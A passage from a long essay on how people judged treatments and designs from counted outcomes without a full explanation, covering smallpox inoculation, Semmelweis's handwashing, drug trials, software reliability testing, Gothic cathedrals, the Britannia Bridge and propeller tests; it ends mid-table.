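Inoculation was safer than natural smallpox among both white and black patients, so the difference between the groups cannot explain its advantage. But natural smallpox was nearly eight times as deadly as inoculation among white patients, and only about two and a half times as deadly among black patients. With only seven deaths, the second ratio is uncertain. If the lower ratio reflects poorer living conditions or nursing, Massey was right that circumstances mattered a good deal, though probably wrong that they explained nearly everything.

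Later doctors used the same method of dividing patients into similar groups. *The introduction of numerical methods to assess the effects of medical interventions* (Tröhler, 2010) describes how the surgeon William Cheselden grouped deaths after bladder stone operations by the patients' age. He lost 3 of 105 children aged ten or under, but 13 of 46 patients over twenty. Without this grouping, a surgeon who operated mainly on children would have looked much more skilful than an equally good colleague who treated adults.

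This method works only for differences that somebody has thought to record. Assigning patients to treatments at random tends to balance unrecorded differences too, but doctors did not adopt it widely until the twentieth century.

### Finding which parts of the recipe matter

By 1765, changes in technique had cut deaths from inoculation to fewer than 1 in 500 patients. Inoculators had added preparations, including special diets, laxatives and mercury, which is poisonous. Because nobody could explain why inoculation worked, nobody could say which additions had helped.

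William Watson, physician to London's Foundling Hospital for abandoned children, doubted that mercury did any good. Deaths were now too rare to show whether it did. By modern standards, an experiment would need more than 20,000 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drug that halved a death rate of 1 in 500. Watson had 74 children, so he asked attendants to count the pocks on each child, because doctors had long known that patients with more pocks were in more danger.

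In October and November 1767 he ran three experiments. Within each, he inoculated all the children at the same time with the same matter. They ate the same food, played in the same fields and slept in the same dormitories. In the first two experiments some children received mercury, some a mild laxative, and some no medicine, because Watson wanted to know what nature would do "unassisted". The James Lind Library's *William Watson's use of controlled clinical experiments in 1767* gives the pock counts:

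| Experiment | Preparation | Children | Average pocks | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mercury with a strong laxative | 10 | 7.2 | 25 |
| 1 | Mild laxative | 10 | 5.7 | 30 |
| 1 | None | 11 | 26.2 | 200 |
| 2 | Mercury | 8 | 72.0 | 440 |
| 2 | Mild laxative | 8 | 26.9 | 64 |
| 2 | None | 7 | 17.9 | 60 |
| 3 | None | 20 | 51.0 | 250 |

Watson concluded that mercury added nothing to a mild laxative, and that matter from old sores, which he used in the third experiment, gave worse results than matter from younger ones. He compared only averages, and a few children had a large effect on them. Without the boy who had 200 pocks, the average for the untreated group in the first experiment falls from 26 to about 9. Without the child who had 440, the average for the mercury group in the second falls from 72 to about 19. A modern reanalysis that ranks the children instead of averaging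 their pocks found no statistically significant difference between any of the preparations, or between any of the sources of matter.

The experiments had other weaknesses. Only one of the 18 untreated children in the first two experiments was a girl, while the other groups had equal numbers of boys and girls. At least nine children in the third experiment supposedly had exactly 45 pocks each, so somebody probably estimated the number or divided a total equally among them.

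Groups this small could easily miss a moderate benefit, so Watson did not prove that mercury was useless. He did give doctors good reason to stop using it, because they should not give a poison without some evidence that it helps, and he had looked for that evidence and found none. He also did not need to know why inoculation worked, because he left out one ingredient, kept the rest the same, and measured something that varied from child to child.

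Inoculating many people also revealed exceptions that doctors could learn from. In the 1760s the surgeon John Fewster inoculated a group in a Gloucestershire village and found several farmers who did not react, though they said they had never had smallpox. One old farmer mentioned having had cowpox. In Art Boylston's account, this observation, rather than the famous story about a milkmaid, led to Edward Jenner's vaccine.

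### When the arithmetic holds

The formula for a run without failures is correct only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. Inoculations often didn't meet this condition. In September 1723 a surgeon near Salisbury inoculated five brothers and sisters and a maid with matter from one boy. If that boy had an unusually mild strain, the six good results would have been closer to one trial than to six. The Newgate prisoners were adults, and any who had already had smallpox would have been in little danger from inoculation. If only three of them were still susceptible, the bound rises from 39 to 63 percent.

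Engineers have the same problem with software, where thousands of tests may repeat nearly the same case. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can make people far too confident. An assessor who doubts that the tests are independent may eventually become less confident as more tests pass. A program with faults should fail at some point if the tests are varied, so a very long run without a failure begins to suggest that the tests are too similar. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that confidence does not fall in this way if the program is simple enough that it might have no faults.

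The failure rate must also stay the same during the trials and afterwards. Art Boylston finds it remarkable that people in the 1720s took this for granted. The rates changed. Natural smallpox killed 14.6 percent of those who caught it in Boston's 1721 epidemic, but about 9 percent in the one Franklin described. By 1765, inoculation had become at least ten times safer, so Jurin's tables greatly overstated its risk.

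*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an argument by Littlewood and Wright that when engineers repair a program after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair made no difference than to discard the earlier results and start again from zero. Although a repair changes the program being tested, a team that restarted the count after each one could keep patching until it got a lucky run.

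Counting outcomes also requires noticing the failures. A death is hard to miss, though Jurin had to decide whether to count one that came nine weeks after inoculation. To notice a wrong answer from a program, a tester needs an independent way of knowing the right one.

### One failure in a billion hours

The rule of three requires a discouraging number of trials when failures have to be extremely rare. In civil aviation, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because it allows about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

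If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it runs for *t* hours without failing with probability e^(−λ*t*). Setting this probability to 5 percent gives *t* of about 3/λ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, engineers need three billion hours without a failure. One copy would have to run for about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running continuously would need about 340 years. If any copy failed in that time, the engineers would have to extend the test.

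Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long testers would have to wait for a failure. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once every ten billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

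Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a person with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for *t₀* hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). After a thousand hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another thousand. To be 95 percent sure of the next thousand, the person would need to have seen 19,000 hours without a failure. Someone who tests a system for a thousand hours and claims it will probably run for a million must have believed nearly that much before the test, and should be able to give reasons for that belief.

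Removing faults one by one does not solve the problem, because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control program whose testers corrected each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

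Engineers might hope to get a reliable system by combining several less reliable programs. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and do so independently, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs were hard for all the programmers. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would need as much testing as they would for a single program.

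Faster testing helps where the system has few decisions to make. An emergency shutdown system, for example, may be called on only once a year, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials rather than the hours. British guidelines for nuclear plants assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. To show that the software does no worse than that, testers need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which a computer may run in days. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agreed that cheap computing had made very large numbers of tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones and whether the testing software recognises a wrong response.

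The British guideline limits how much a plant's safety can depend on its software, so designers have to add other safeguards. Another approach is to limit exposure at first, which keeps the risk small while evidence builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for introducing self-driving vehicles in stages, in which safe running at each stage supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead. Each new version of the software reopens the question of how much testing is enough, because the earlier hours count fully only if the change has made nothing worse.

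## Results without an accepted explanation: handwashing and modern medicines

Nobody in the 1720s could say why inoculation made smallpox milder, but Jurin's counts gave people good reason to accept it. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna, had both striking figures and an explanation for a much simpler measure, washing hands in a chlorine solution. Many colleagues adopted the washing but rejected his explanation, and some doubted that the washing had any effect. Doctors now prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain, and they have also killed patients with drugs whose explanation seemed convincing. They still disagree about how much a missing or disputed mechanism should count against a good result.

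### Two clinics in one hospital

Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. From late 1840, medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. The clinics took turns admitting women for 24 hours at a time, except that the first had a double turn each weekend. Many of the women died of childbed fever, an infection after birth that can spread into the blood. Semmelweis (2008), in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*, a modern reprint of parts of his 1861 book, gives the deaths for each year:

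| Year | First clinic: deaths / births | Rate | Second clinic: deaths / births | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 237 / 3,036 | 7.8% | 86 / 2,442 | 3.5% |
| 1842 | 518 / 3,287 | 15.8% | 202 / 2,659 | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 274 / 3,060 | 9.0% | 164 / 2,739 | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 260 / 3,157 | 8.2% | 68 / 2,956 | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 241 / 3,492 | 6.9% | 66 / 3,241 | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 459 / 4,010 | 11.4% | 105 / 3,754 | 2.8% |
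| 1847 (washing from mid-May) | 176 / 3,490 | 5.0% | 32 / 3,306 | 1.0% |
| 1848 (washing all year) | 45 / 3,556 | 1.3% | 43 / 3,219 | 1.3% |

The true gap before 1847 was wider than this, because in bad months the first clinic sent its sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count against it. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) reports Semmelweis's estimate that the clinic transferred 60 to 80 of the 255 women admitted in May 1841.

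Doctors commonly blamed childbed fever on the atmosphere. That could hardly explain why two clinics in the same hospital differed so much, unless the air caused harm only in combination with something local. One of Semmelweis's later critics had suggested this, so Semmelweis also compared death rates by month. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) shows how he used tables that most modern editors leave out. Every month had low death rates in some years and very high ones in others. January's rate, for example, was 20.8 percent in 1842 and 3.2 percent in 1847.

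The rooms were not to blame either, because when the hospital had the two clinics exchange wards, the higher death rate moved with the first clinic. Crowding seemed an unlikely cause because the second clinic was often fuller, as women who knew the first clinic's reputation tried to avoid it. Semmelweis also found 24 months in which the first clinic had fewer births than in its busiest month but a higher death rate. He had women give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the second clinic, and he asked the priest who brought the last rites to stop ringing his bell. The hospital halved the number of students in case their examinations were too rough. Deaths fell at first, but the improvement was gone within three months.

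Semmelweis was probably wrong to dismiss crowding. Stang and colleagues found that death rates rose with the number of women in the clinic during periods when transfers no longer distorted the records. Crowding may have made both clinics more dangerous, but it does not explain the difference in their death rates.

### What happened after the washing began

In March 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. His body showed the same inflammation as those of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that the knife had carried matter from the corpse into Kolletschka's blood, and that doctors and students were carrying the same matter from the dissecting room to women in labour; student midwives did not dissect. Soap did not remove the smell of corpses from the hands, so in mid-May he began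 making everyone wash their hands in chlorine on entering the labour room.

The death rate fell from 18.3 percent in April to 2.2 percent in June. In Stang and colleagues' corrected figures, it was 11.3 percent between July 1840 and October 1846 and 2.0 percent in the 21 months after washing began. The death rate of newborns in the first clinic also fell, from 7.6 percent in 1841–1846 to 4.2 percent in 1848, while in the second clinic it fell only from 3.8 to 3.2 percent.

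But the clinic's death rate had been about as low earlier that year, without chlorine. From January to March 1847, 27 of 928 women died, or 2.9 percent. From June to December, with washing, 56 of 1,841 died, or 3.0 percent. Semmelweis explained that another doctor had held his post that winter, and that this doctor and his students seldom went to autopsies. Semmelweis dissected often, and deaths rose sharply in April after he came back. This fits his theory well, but he worked it out afterwards, and a sceptic at the end of 1847 could reasonably have been unconvinced.

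The results for 1848 are much harder to dismiss. The first clinic's death rate was 1.3 percent that year, while its lowest annual rate between 1833 and 1846 had been 3.0 percent. In 1846 its rate was four times the second clinic's, and by 1848 the two were the same. A general lull in the disease cannot explain this, because the second clinic's rate did not fall between 1847 and 1848. Stang and colleagues point out that healthier women may have been better at avoiding the first clinic. That would explain some of the original gap, but not why it closed so quickly.

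### Why many colleagues were not persuaded

Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, argue that the main objection was about logic, though popular accounts blame prejudice. They translate an 1850 editorial from a Paris medical journal. Its writer accepted that deaths had fallen but saw no proof that handwashing was the reason, given the "capricious and singular fluctuations" of such epidemics. Johann Klein, who ran the first clinic, thought the same. This was a good objection to the 1847 figures but a weak one to the 1848 comparison between the clinics.

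Semmelweis's supporters had also presented his case badly. The first published report, an editorial by Ferdinand von Hebra in December 1847, compared a death rate of 18 percent before washing with 2.45 percent afterwards. Hebra based the first figure on April and May alone, leaving out the three months before them, when death rates were lower.

Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, replied that the fall in deaths could be chance and that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill anyone. His second objection, about mechanism, was sensible at the time because a trace of an ordinary poison does little harm. A trace of bacteria can do more because they multiply, but doctors did not yet think of bacteria as a cause of disease.

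Semmelweis's theory was also incomplete, and this harmed his patients. He thought the danger came only from corpses, so he had examiners wash in chlorine once, at the door, and let them use soap between patients. In October 1847 the examiners began their rounds with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the womb. Of the twelve women then in labour, eleven died. Semmelweis concluded that matter from living patients could be just as dangerous, and required chlorine washing after any examination that might have contaminated the hands.

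Semmelweis eventually claimed that all childbed fever came from decaying animal matter, which he called the "only eternally true cause" in an open letter of 1862, quoted in Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909). He made this cause part of the definition of the disease, whereas doctors at the time defined diseases by their symptoms or autopsy findings and expected each to have many causes. *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* finds that none of the first people to respond, including his supporters, accepted a single necessary cause. They were partly right, because the bacteria that cause the disease can come from the throat of a healthy midwife as well as from decaying matter.

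*What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) shows that a doctor could reject Semmelweis's theory and keep his practice of chlorine washing. Carl Braun, who took over Semmelweis's post in 1849, listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses twenty-eighth, but he still required the washing. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, about 2.5 percent of his patients died, compared with 2.2 percent under Semmelweis after washing began.

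Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, say staff at the first clinic washed their hands only half-heartedly after Semmelweis left, citing its death rate of 9.1 percent in 1854. But by then Braun had left the post, and the second clinic's rate had also jumped, to 6.2 percent, so careless washing in the first clinic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

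Status and politics mattered too, though nobody can say how much. Accepting the result meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women with their own hands, and that midwives had been safer. Younger professors used Semmelweis's success against Klein, who did not renew Semmelweis's appointment in 1849. Semmelweis published his own full account only in 1861, but Friedrich Wieger, a visiting obstetrician from Strasbourg, had printed the yearly figures in 1849, so the delay must have mattered less than people often suppose. Some reactions were favourable. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice of January 1852, called his evidence "overwhelming".

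### More counting or a mechanism?

Semmelweis tried to answer his critics with animal experiments. In 1849 he put infected fluids into the wombs of nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven developed changes like those in the women. One opponent replied that such large doses of pus would naturally poison a rabbit. Joseph Skoda, a supporter, had proposed collecting more hospital statistics, but he thought they would matter less if the animal experiments succeeded. Professor Brücke, who ran a second series of experiments with unclear results, advised Semmelweis to go back to the clinical trial.

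Scholl explains that the clinic's figures were good evidence that washing prevented deaths, but they did not show why. If corpses had played no part in the disease and traces of chlorine on the doctors' hands had cured it, deaths would have fallen just the same.

Lynøe and colleagues think Semmelweis might have succeeded if he had treated washing as a "black box", reporting only what the doctors did and how many women died. Braun's behaviour gives some support to this idea. But a doctor with no account of what chlorine removes would not know when to wash. The disaster of October 1847 shows that a partly wrong account is also dangerous, because the theory about corpses had made soap seem sufficient between patients.

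### How explanation became optional

American law eventually came to require trials. From 1938, drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Makers now had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. They do not have to explain how the drug works, but the label must say so if the mechanism is unknown. The same standard applies to a molecule proposed by an AI model.

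The Food and Drug Administration's rules for drug studies address most of the objections Semmelweis met. They require a valid comparison group, a way of assigning patients that makes the groups similar, and precautions against bias in judging the results. The agency usually reserves comparisons with earlier patients for drugs whose effect is obvious, such as general anaesthetics, or for diseases with a high and predictable death rate, whereas the death rate from childbed fever was very unpredictable.

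The agency also had experts review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962. It judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

Three familiar medicines show how long an explanation can take, and how incomplete it can remain:

| Medicine | In use since | What researchers have found | What they still cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
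| Inhaled anaesthetics | 1846 | They act on proteins in nerve cells and dampen signals | Which proteins matter most, and how the effects add up to unconsciousness |
| Aspirin | 1899 | It blocks an enzyme that makes prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever (discovered in 1971) | How it contributes to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children recovering from a virus |
| Lithium for mania | 1949 | It inhibits several enzymes inside cells | Which of these effects steadies mood |

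Surgeons could trust ether because patients fell asleep within minutes and did not respond to the knife. Lithium was harder to judge, because mania often passes without treatment.

### A convincing mechanism that raised deaths

People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats, and those who get many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppress extra beats by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart muscle cells. The case for prescribing them went roughly like this:

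1. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
2. The drugs suppress extra beats.
3. Therefore the drugs will prevent sudden deaths.

The first two statements are true. The third follows only if the extra beats help cause the deaths, rather than just being a sign of a damaged heart, and if the drugs do no comparable harm.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes the 1,498 patients in the main comparison, who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and averaged at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only people whose extra beats were largely suppressed entered the main comparison, so the researchers had checked the second premise in every patient. They then randomly gave each patient either the drug that had worked for them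 (encainide or flecainide) or a placebo, a dummy pill.

They stopped giving both drugs in 1989, when an interim count showed more deaths among the people taking them. The full report, published in 1991, covered an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths from any cause | Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 (8.3%) | 43 |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 (3.5%) | 16 |

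That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, and most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers then tested a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats.

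As with bloodletting, doctors could not have discovered this harm from ordinary practice. More than nine in ten patients on the drugs were still alive when the trial ended, and their heart tracings looked better than before. Researchers could see the harm only by comparing the treated patients with the placebo group.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of medical AI systems whose reasoning doctors cannot follow. His argument has three main premises:

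1. Medical theories about diseases and drugs are often incomplete or wrong.
2. People can measure how well a treatment or a diagnostic system performs without knowing how it works.
3. If doctors choose a less accurate method because they can explain it, some patients will come to avoidable harm.

He concludes that doctors should not insist on an explanation when careful tests show that the unexplained method is more accurate.

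The arrhythmia trial strongly supports the first premise, and London gives other examples. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though researchers usually have a theory of why each should work. For a long time, surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed otherwise.

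The second premise is weaker, because a performance measurement may not hold under other conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than others. This was accurate for the hospital records, because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have removed the care that made the prediction true. One remedy is to approve a system only for the task it was tested on, but then somebody has to notice when the task changes. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and advises against letting unexplained systems act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI.

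The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that a causal claim in medicine normally needs both statistical evidence that the treatment makes a difference to patients and evidence of a mechanism. Evidence of a mechanism helps to rule out confounding, which can make statistics misleading. The statistics are needed because a treatment may have some other effect that outweighs the known mechanism, as happened with the arrhythmia drugs. Russo and Williamson do not require researchers to know every step of the mechanism, only to have good evidence that there is one.

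They thought Semmelweis could not have met this standard before the germ theory. Scholl finds that too pessimistic. He thinks that in 1850, a solid demonstration that matter from corpses causes blood poisoning might have been enough of a mechanism.

Russo and Williamson's argument is persuasive for the figures of 1847, when people had reason to suspect chance or an epidemic's natural decline. It is less persuasive for large randomised trials, which deal with confounding directly. It would have been unwise to refuse ether until someone had explained it. London and his opponents would all have wanted the arrhythmia drugs tested, and they disagree mainly about whether a good trial is enough by itself. A good trial is usually enough for patients like those in it, on the same dose. Knowing the mechanism becomes more useful when a doctor has to treat different patients or change the dose.

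### Which doses, combinations and patients

Knowing how a drug works can help people choose the dose. Aspirin, for example, permanently disables its target enzyme. Most cells make more of the enzyme, but platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, have no nucleus and cannot replace it during their life of about ten days. This explains why a daily dose of 75 to 100 milligrams can help prevent clots, though people take several times as much for a headache. It also explains why taking ibuprofen before aspirin can be a problem. Ibuprofen occupies the same part of the enzyme for a few hours and may keep aspirin from disabling it.

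Knowing even part of a mechanism can be useful. Doctors do not know how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium. Some diuretics, or a sudden change to a low-salt diet, make the kidneys retain lithium, which can raise the amount in the blood to a poisonous level. A trial that excluded people on diuretics would not have revealed the danger from those drugs.

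The hardest question is often which patients a result applies to. After the arrhythmia trial, doctors stopped giving flecainide to people with almost any structural heart disease, including kinds the trial had not studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that this restriction was too broad. It attributes the deaths in the trial to scars and poor blood supply left by heart attacks, at a time when few patients had their arteries reopened. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, and in scarred muscle a slowed signal can circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. The drug may therefore be much less risky for people without such damage.

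The evidence so far is encouraging but thin. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports no cardiac arrests among 175 children who took the drug, but only 20 of them had been born with a heart defect. By the formula for a run without failures, no arrests among 20 children is compatible with a true risk of up to 14 percent. In a larger group of 229 children with heart defects or diseased heart muscle, 3 percent had an arrest, and the drug appeared no riskier than other rhythm drugs. That study had no placebo group. Doctors in the 1980s also lacked that comparison, so they did not notice that their drugs were killing people.

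## Varying the design: cathedrals, a tubular bridge and propellers

Doctors learn from a drug trial what one treatment does at particular doses in particular patients. Builders often need to know how far they can change a design, for example how much higher they can raise a vault. Before the nineteenth century they could seldom calculate the answer, so they relied on rules that had worked in earlier buildings and learned from the ones that fell. Later engineers found the limits faster by testing many small versions of a design, often until they broke.

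### Why masons could enlarge a church

Gothic masons designed largely by proportion. They made the depth of a buttress (a mass of masonry that props a wall from outside) a fixed fraction of the vault's width. If the fraction was a quarter, a vault 8 metres wide needed buttresses 2 metres deep. *Geometry and equilibrium* argues that the masons had a theory, which they called *scientia*, and that it consisted of geometry. They could use it to design a new church, but not to calculate the forces in an existing one.

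In 1638 Galileo showed why this kind of rule fails for beams. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy. That weight acts over twice the length, so it bends the beam 16 times as hard, but the thicker beam can resist only eight times as much bending. The stress, or force on each unit of area, therefore doubles. A beam that uses 5 percent of its strength to hold itself up will break under its own weight at 20 times the size.

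Stress also doubles in a stone vault when its size doubles. A structure can fail because it is too weak, too flexible or unstable, but the engineer Jacques Heyman (2025) explains in *Introduction* that usually only stability is critical in masonry, so masons could usually ignore the rise in stress. According to Ingenia's *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, a column of medium sandstone could rise 2 kilometres before its own weight crushed the base. The tallest Gothic vault, at Beauvais in France, is 48 metres high. The piers at Beauvais also carry the vault and roof and resist the wind, but the stresses in them are still very low.

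A church that balances at one size will balance at another if its shape stays the same. The vault pushes outward, and the buttress must be heavy and deep enough not to tip over. If a mason doubles every dimension, the vault pushes eight times as hard at twice the height, so its tipping effect is 16 times as large. The buttress is also eight times as heavy, and its weight acts twice as far from the edge over which it would tip, so its resistance is 16 times as large too.

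Unlike masters who kept to a fixed fraction, the late-Gothic Spanish architect Rodrigo Gil wrote rules that made buttresses more slender as the building grew, whereas Galileo's result would suggest making them thicker. If Gil's large churches were sound, the fixed fraction must have made buttresses much thicker than necessary at that size.

A correct theory can mislead people who apply it to the wrong problem. Heyman (2018), in *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings*, warns that engineers who repair cathedrals have usually trained on steel and reinforced concrete, for which they calculate exact stresses to meet accepted limits. In an old church, a leaning pier may be close to falling even though the stresses are well within any limit.

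### Craft and science at Milan

Builders began Milan Cathedral in 1386 and then argued for years about how high to make it. Gabriele Stornaloco proposed fitting the cross-section into an equilateral triangle. The church was 96 braccia (a local unit of length) wide, and *On the Stornaloco's Project of the Equilateral Triangular Section* (Tanigawa, 1993) gives the height of the triangle as 84. The exact height would be about 83.1 braccia, but the slightly larger figure gave the builders a simple ratio of width to height, 8 to 7, that they could measure out on site.

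The cathedral's administrators consulted masters about the design in 1392 and 1400. At a meeting on 25 January 1400, the French expert Jean Mignot criticised the local masters' work with the phrase *ars sine scientia nihil est*, "craft without science is nothing". The local masters replied that science without craft is nothing. Mignot thought the buttresses were too thin. His opponents answered that pointed arches do not push on buttresses. In fact they do, though less than round arches.

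*"Ars Sine Scientia" or rather "Ars Sine Geometria"?* argues that by *scientia* Mignot meant geometry, and that he wanted to return to Stornaloco's project because its proportions matched the perfection of God's world. If so, he had no better account of the forces than the Milanese did. Gray (2026), in *A New Perspective on "Ars" and "Scientia"*, finds that earlier scholars overlooked how much the masters from different countries worked together. The administrators had to choose between experts with conflicting rules when nobody could calculate how hard the vault would push.

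### The collapse at Beauvais

In November 1284, the flying buttresses at Beauvais Cathedral twisted and broke. These half-arches carried the vault's push across to the outer supports, and without them the choir vault fell after standing for more than a decade. *History of Beauvais Cathedral* suggests that a storm set off the collapse, because the building rises above the nearby plateau and catches the wind. The rounded east end suffered little damage, and the timber roof stayed in place over the gap.

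Engineers still disagree about the cause. Heyman calculated that the structure was stable, which led people to think the collapse was an accident. Quintas (1995) analysed the vault as a thin shell resting on the arches across the choir as well as on its ribs, and found those arches could not have carried the load. Como (2010), in *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284*, blames the slender piers. The load on them was off-centre, and mortar slowly deforms under a steady load, so they could have bent a little more each year until they buckled. The foundations do not seem to have been at fault.

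Como's explanation would account for the delay, but so would a severe storm that happened to come after ten or fifteen years. Both explanations could be right, since a storm could have brought down piers that were already bent. Heyman's calculation is good evidence that the intended shape could stand, but it is weaker evidence about a choir that had been deforming for years.

The masons rebuilt the choir by about 1340, keeping the height but adding piers between the old ones. The vault still stands, so they found a remedy without knowing the cause. But they could not tell whether the old choir had collapsed because it was too tall, because it was too slender or through bad luck, so the collapse was little help to anyone planning a different church.

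### A tube for trains

In the 1840s the engineer Robert Stephenson had to take a railway across the Menai Strait in north Wales. He proposed a bridge of wrought-iron tubes, the longest spanning 460 feet, with trains running inside them. Nobody had built such a tube, and engineers had no reliable way to calculate its strength. Stephenson asked William Fairbairn, who had experience with iron ships, to test models. Fairbairn realised that he could not simply scale up the results and recommended that the mathematician Eaton Hodgkinson derive formulas from them.

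A load on a beam squeezes the top and stretches the bottom. Engineers were used to cast iron, which is weak when stretched, so they expected the bottom to fail first. But in many of the model tubes, the thin plates on top buckled under loads far too small to crush the iron.

Fairbairn tried round, oval and rectangular tubes. He gave one oval and one rectangular tube a fin along the top and set them on supports 18 feet 6 inches apart. They failed at 6,867 and 8,812 pounds, and he concluded that he needed to distribute the metal differently. Of three other rectangular tubes, one tore through its rivet holes, another buckled on top, and the last failed when its sides tore away from the top and bottom at the same moment. From these tests he estimated how to divide the iron between top and bottom so that neither would be much weaker than the other.

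By September 1845 he had sketched a tube with a row of square cells along its top. The cells' upright walls stiffen the plates, much as the ridges inside corrugated cardboard stiffen the sheets. Fairbairn and Hodgkinson then tested a large model, one-sixth of full size, strengthening whichever part failed before loading it again. It first failed at about 35 tons. After the team added only 5 hundredweight (560 pounds) of iron, it held until 56.3 tons, about 60 percent more, when the bottom tore through the solid plates, as Fairbairn reports. After further work, it carried 58 tons for 18 hours.

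They also turned the model on its side and loaded it to imitate the wind. Fairbairn had assumed a wind pressure of 50 pounds per square foot, or about 7½ tons on the model. The model carried 12 tons, 1.6 times that load, before he stopped to keep it intact for its final test. He was sure it would have carried about 21 tons, or 2.8 times the assumed load.

Galileo's result made the step from model to full size difficult. A tube six times as large in every dimension can carry 36 times the total load but weighs 216 times as much. Suppose a model weighs 5 tons and breaks when the total load, including its own weight, reaches 60 tons, or 12 times its weight. The full-size tube would weigh 1,080 tons and break at 2,160, only twice its weight, which leaves less than 1,080 tons for the trains. An engineer who had seen only the model might think the design far stronger than it needed to be.

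The tests settled the main features of the design. *Engineering Wonders of the World* credits the tests with showing that rectangular tubes with a strengthened top were better than round or oval ones. Hodgkinson found that round cells resisted crushing better than square ones, but the engineers chose rectangular cells for practical reasons. The Britannia Bridge opened in 1850 and carried trains until a fire in 1970.

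### Forty-eight propellers

Similarly, early airplane designers knew that a propeller blade works much like a wing, but could not reliably calculate how a particular propeller would perform. In 1917 William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began testing wooden models, each 3 feet across, in a wind tunnel. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first 48, which covered every combination of the values chosen for five features. One feature was pitch, the distance a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood. Efficiency is the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into useful pull.

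| Feature | Versions tested | Usually more efficient | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch divided by diameter | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Higher | Lower pitch was better when the airplane moved slowly for the propeller's speed |
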